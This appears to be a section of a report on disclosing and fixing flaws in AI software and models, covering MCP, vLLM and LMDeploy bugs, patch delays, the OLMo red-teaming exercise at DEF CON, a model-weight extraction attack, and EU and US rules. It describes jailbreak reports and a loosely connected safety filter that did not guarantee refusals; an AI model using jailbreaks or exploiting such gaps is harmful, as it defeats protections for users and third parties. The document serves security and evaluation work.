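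OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argues that Anthropic could protect applications built on the official code by restricting that code to approved commands. Anthropic declined and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX says Anthropic regards the design as a secure default and leaves application developers to check commands, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on record.

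Anthropic has a reasonable case, because the feature is meant to start programs and a list of approved commands would block some legitimate tools. But without a central restriction, every application needs its own check, and OX's research led to more than ten serious CVE entries for applications without adequate checks. OX sells security products and has an interest in alarming figures. Its headline figure of up to 200,000 servers is far larger than the 7,000 or so it lists as exposed.

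Developers who build on the disputed software can sometimes fix the problem without the original developer. PyTorch opens one of its connections on every network a machine is on, even if the program specifies a single address, and its developers consider this intentional. The developers of vLLM, which uses PyTorch, had expected the connection to stay private. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* records that three parties independently reported the resulting flaw, and that vLLM itself now restricts the connection.

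Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the reported flaw moderate instead of critical because the company's products keep vLLM on an isolated network by default, but it warns that customers who change that configuration could be affected. The lower rating is probably fair for most of Red Hat's customers but could mislead an operator with an unusual network. JFrog's score of 9.8 out of 10 for LMCache applies only to servers that other machines can reach, so it could overstate the risk to isolated servers.

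### From repair to installation

A repair may leave the faulty code in place. vLLM had a copy of the pickle flaw that Oligo found, and dealt with it by making a newer engine the default, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025). Operators who chose to keep using the old engine still had the flaw.

Attackers can move faster than operators once a flaw is public. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers began exploiting a flaw in LMDeploy less than 13 hours after its disclosure. The flaw let them make the server fetch data from a company's internal network. An operator who installs updates once a week applies them three and a half days late on average, even if every update works the first time.

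Some operators are much later than that. In June, when attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM's connection tests that already had a fix, CISA gave American civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. It allowed only three days for the Ray flaw that worked through browsers. Most companies that run the same software have no such deadline, because these orders don't cover them.

### Reporting flaws in a model

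The usual process suits a flaw that an examiner can reproduce and a programmer can repair in one place. In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI tried a version of it on its open language model, OLMo, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 in total. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the panel that judged the reports learned.

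To earn the main reward, a participant had to show that OLMo systematically contradicted its documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because they showed a single example of a known failure. If the documentation says that a safety filter misses 2% of harmful requests, one missed request is consistent with that. Eight misses in 100 requests would be good evidence against it, because a filter with a 2% miss rate would miss that many in only about one in 1,000 such trials. This reasoning requires that the participant chose the 100 requests before seeing the answers. The organisers recorded every prompt and answer so that nobody could submit only the failures.

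Participants used to software flaws found this frustrating, so the panel added $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside the $500 rewards for systematic failures. People then began mass-producing jailbreaks, and by the end of the first day the panel had excluded them from the $50 reward. One security engineer started with single prompts, later demonstrated broader failures, and earned $2,350 in all.

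The panel's standard works better for accidental failures than for attacks. A lawyer who relies on a model's answers should care how often they are wrong. But an attacker can find one prompt that works and reuse it, so a low average failure rate is less reassuring. The panel had a good practical reason to limit payments for single jailbreaks, but one that works reliably can still be a serious finding.

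OLMo's documentation seemed to support using it for legal advice, but another participant, a policy researcher, showed that it readily gave such advice and that some of it was wrong or invented. The panel changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to prevent harm among responsible users, and it took far less time than retraining would have. But OLMo still gave the same answers, so anyone who did not read the documentation was no safer.

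The panel also found that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more loosely than intended. When the filter flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. Nobody had told the participants about this, and many of their reports reflected it. Even with an unusually open model, outsiders could not tell which part of the system they were testing.

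A model flaw can also affect several companies at once. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) how to recover one layer of a closed model's weights through its public interface. The attack worked on models from OpenAI and Google, and both companies changed their services to hinder it. This flaw was fairly easy to address because the companies could change the interface without retraining the models. If a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company may need different training or filters, and the first to publish its repair may reveal the method to people attacking the other four.

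### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers software and devices sold in the EU. From 11 September 2026, Article 14 requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a repair or other remedy becoming available.

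Only an attack triggers this duty, so JFrog's report alone would not have done so. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also address vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. The Act exempts people who publish free software outside any commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for foundations that support such software. A company that sells a product containing LMCache would have to address LMCache's flaws in that product, whatever the volunteers did.

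Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. Signing is voluntary, and developers do it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They are excused from the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

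After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They may not sue evaluators who follow the rules, and may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. These terms provide much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues asked for, but only for evaluators the developer has accepted.

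The SAFE AI Act, an American discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers would then have less control over access. The Act would also make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them more reason to repair flaws that mainly harm other people. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
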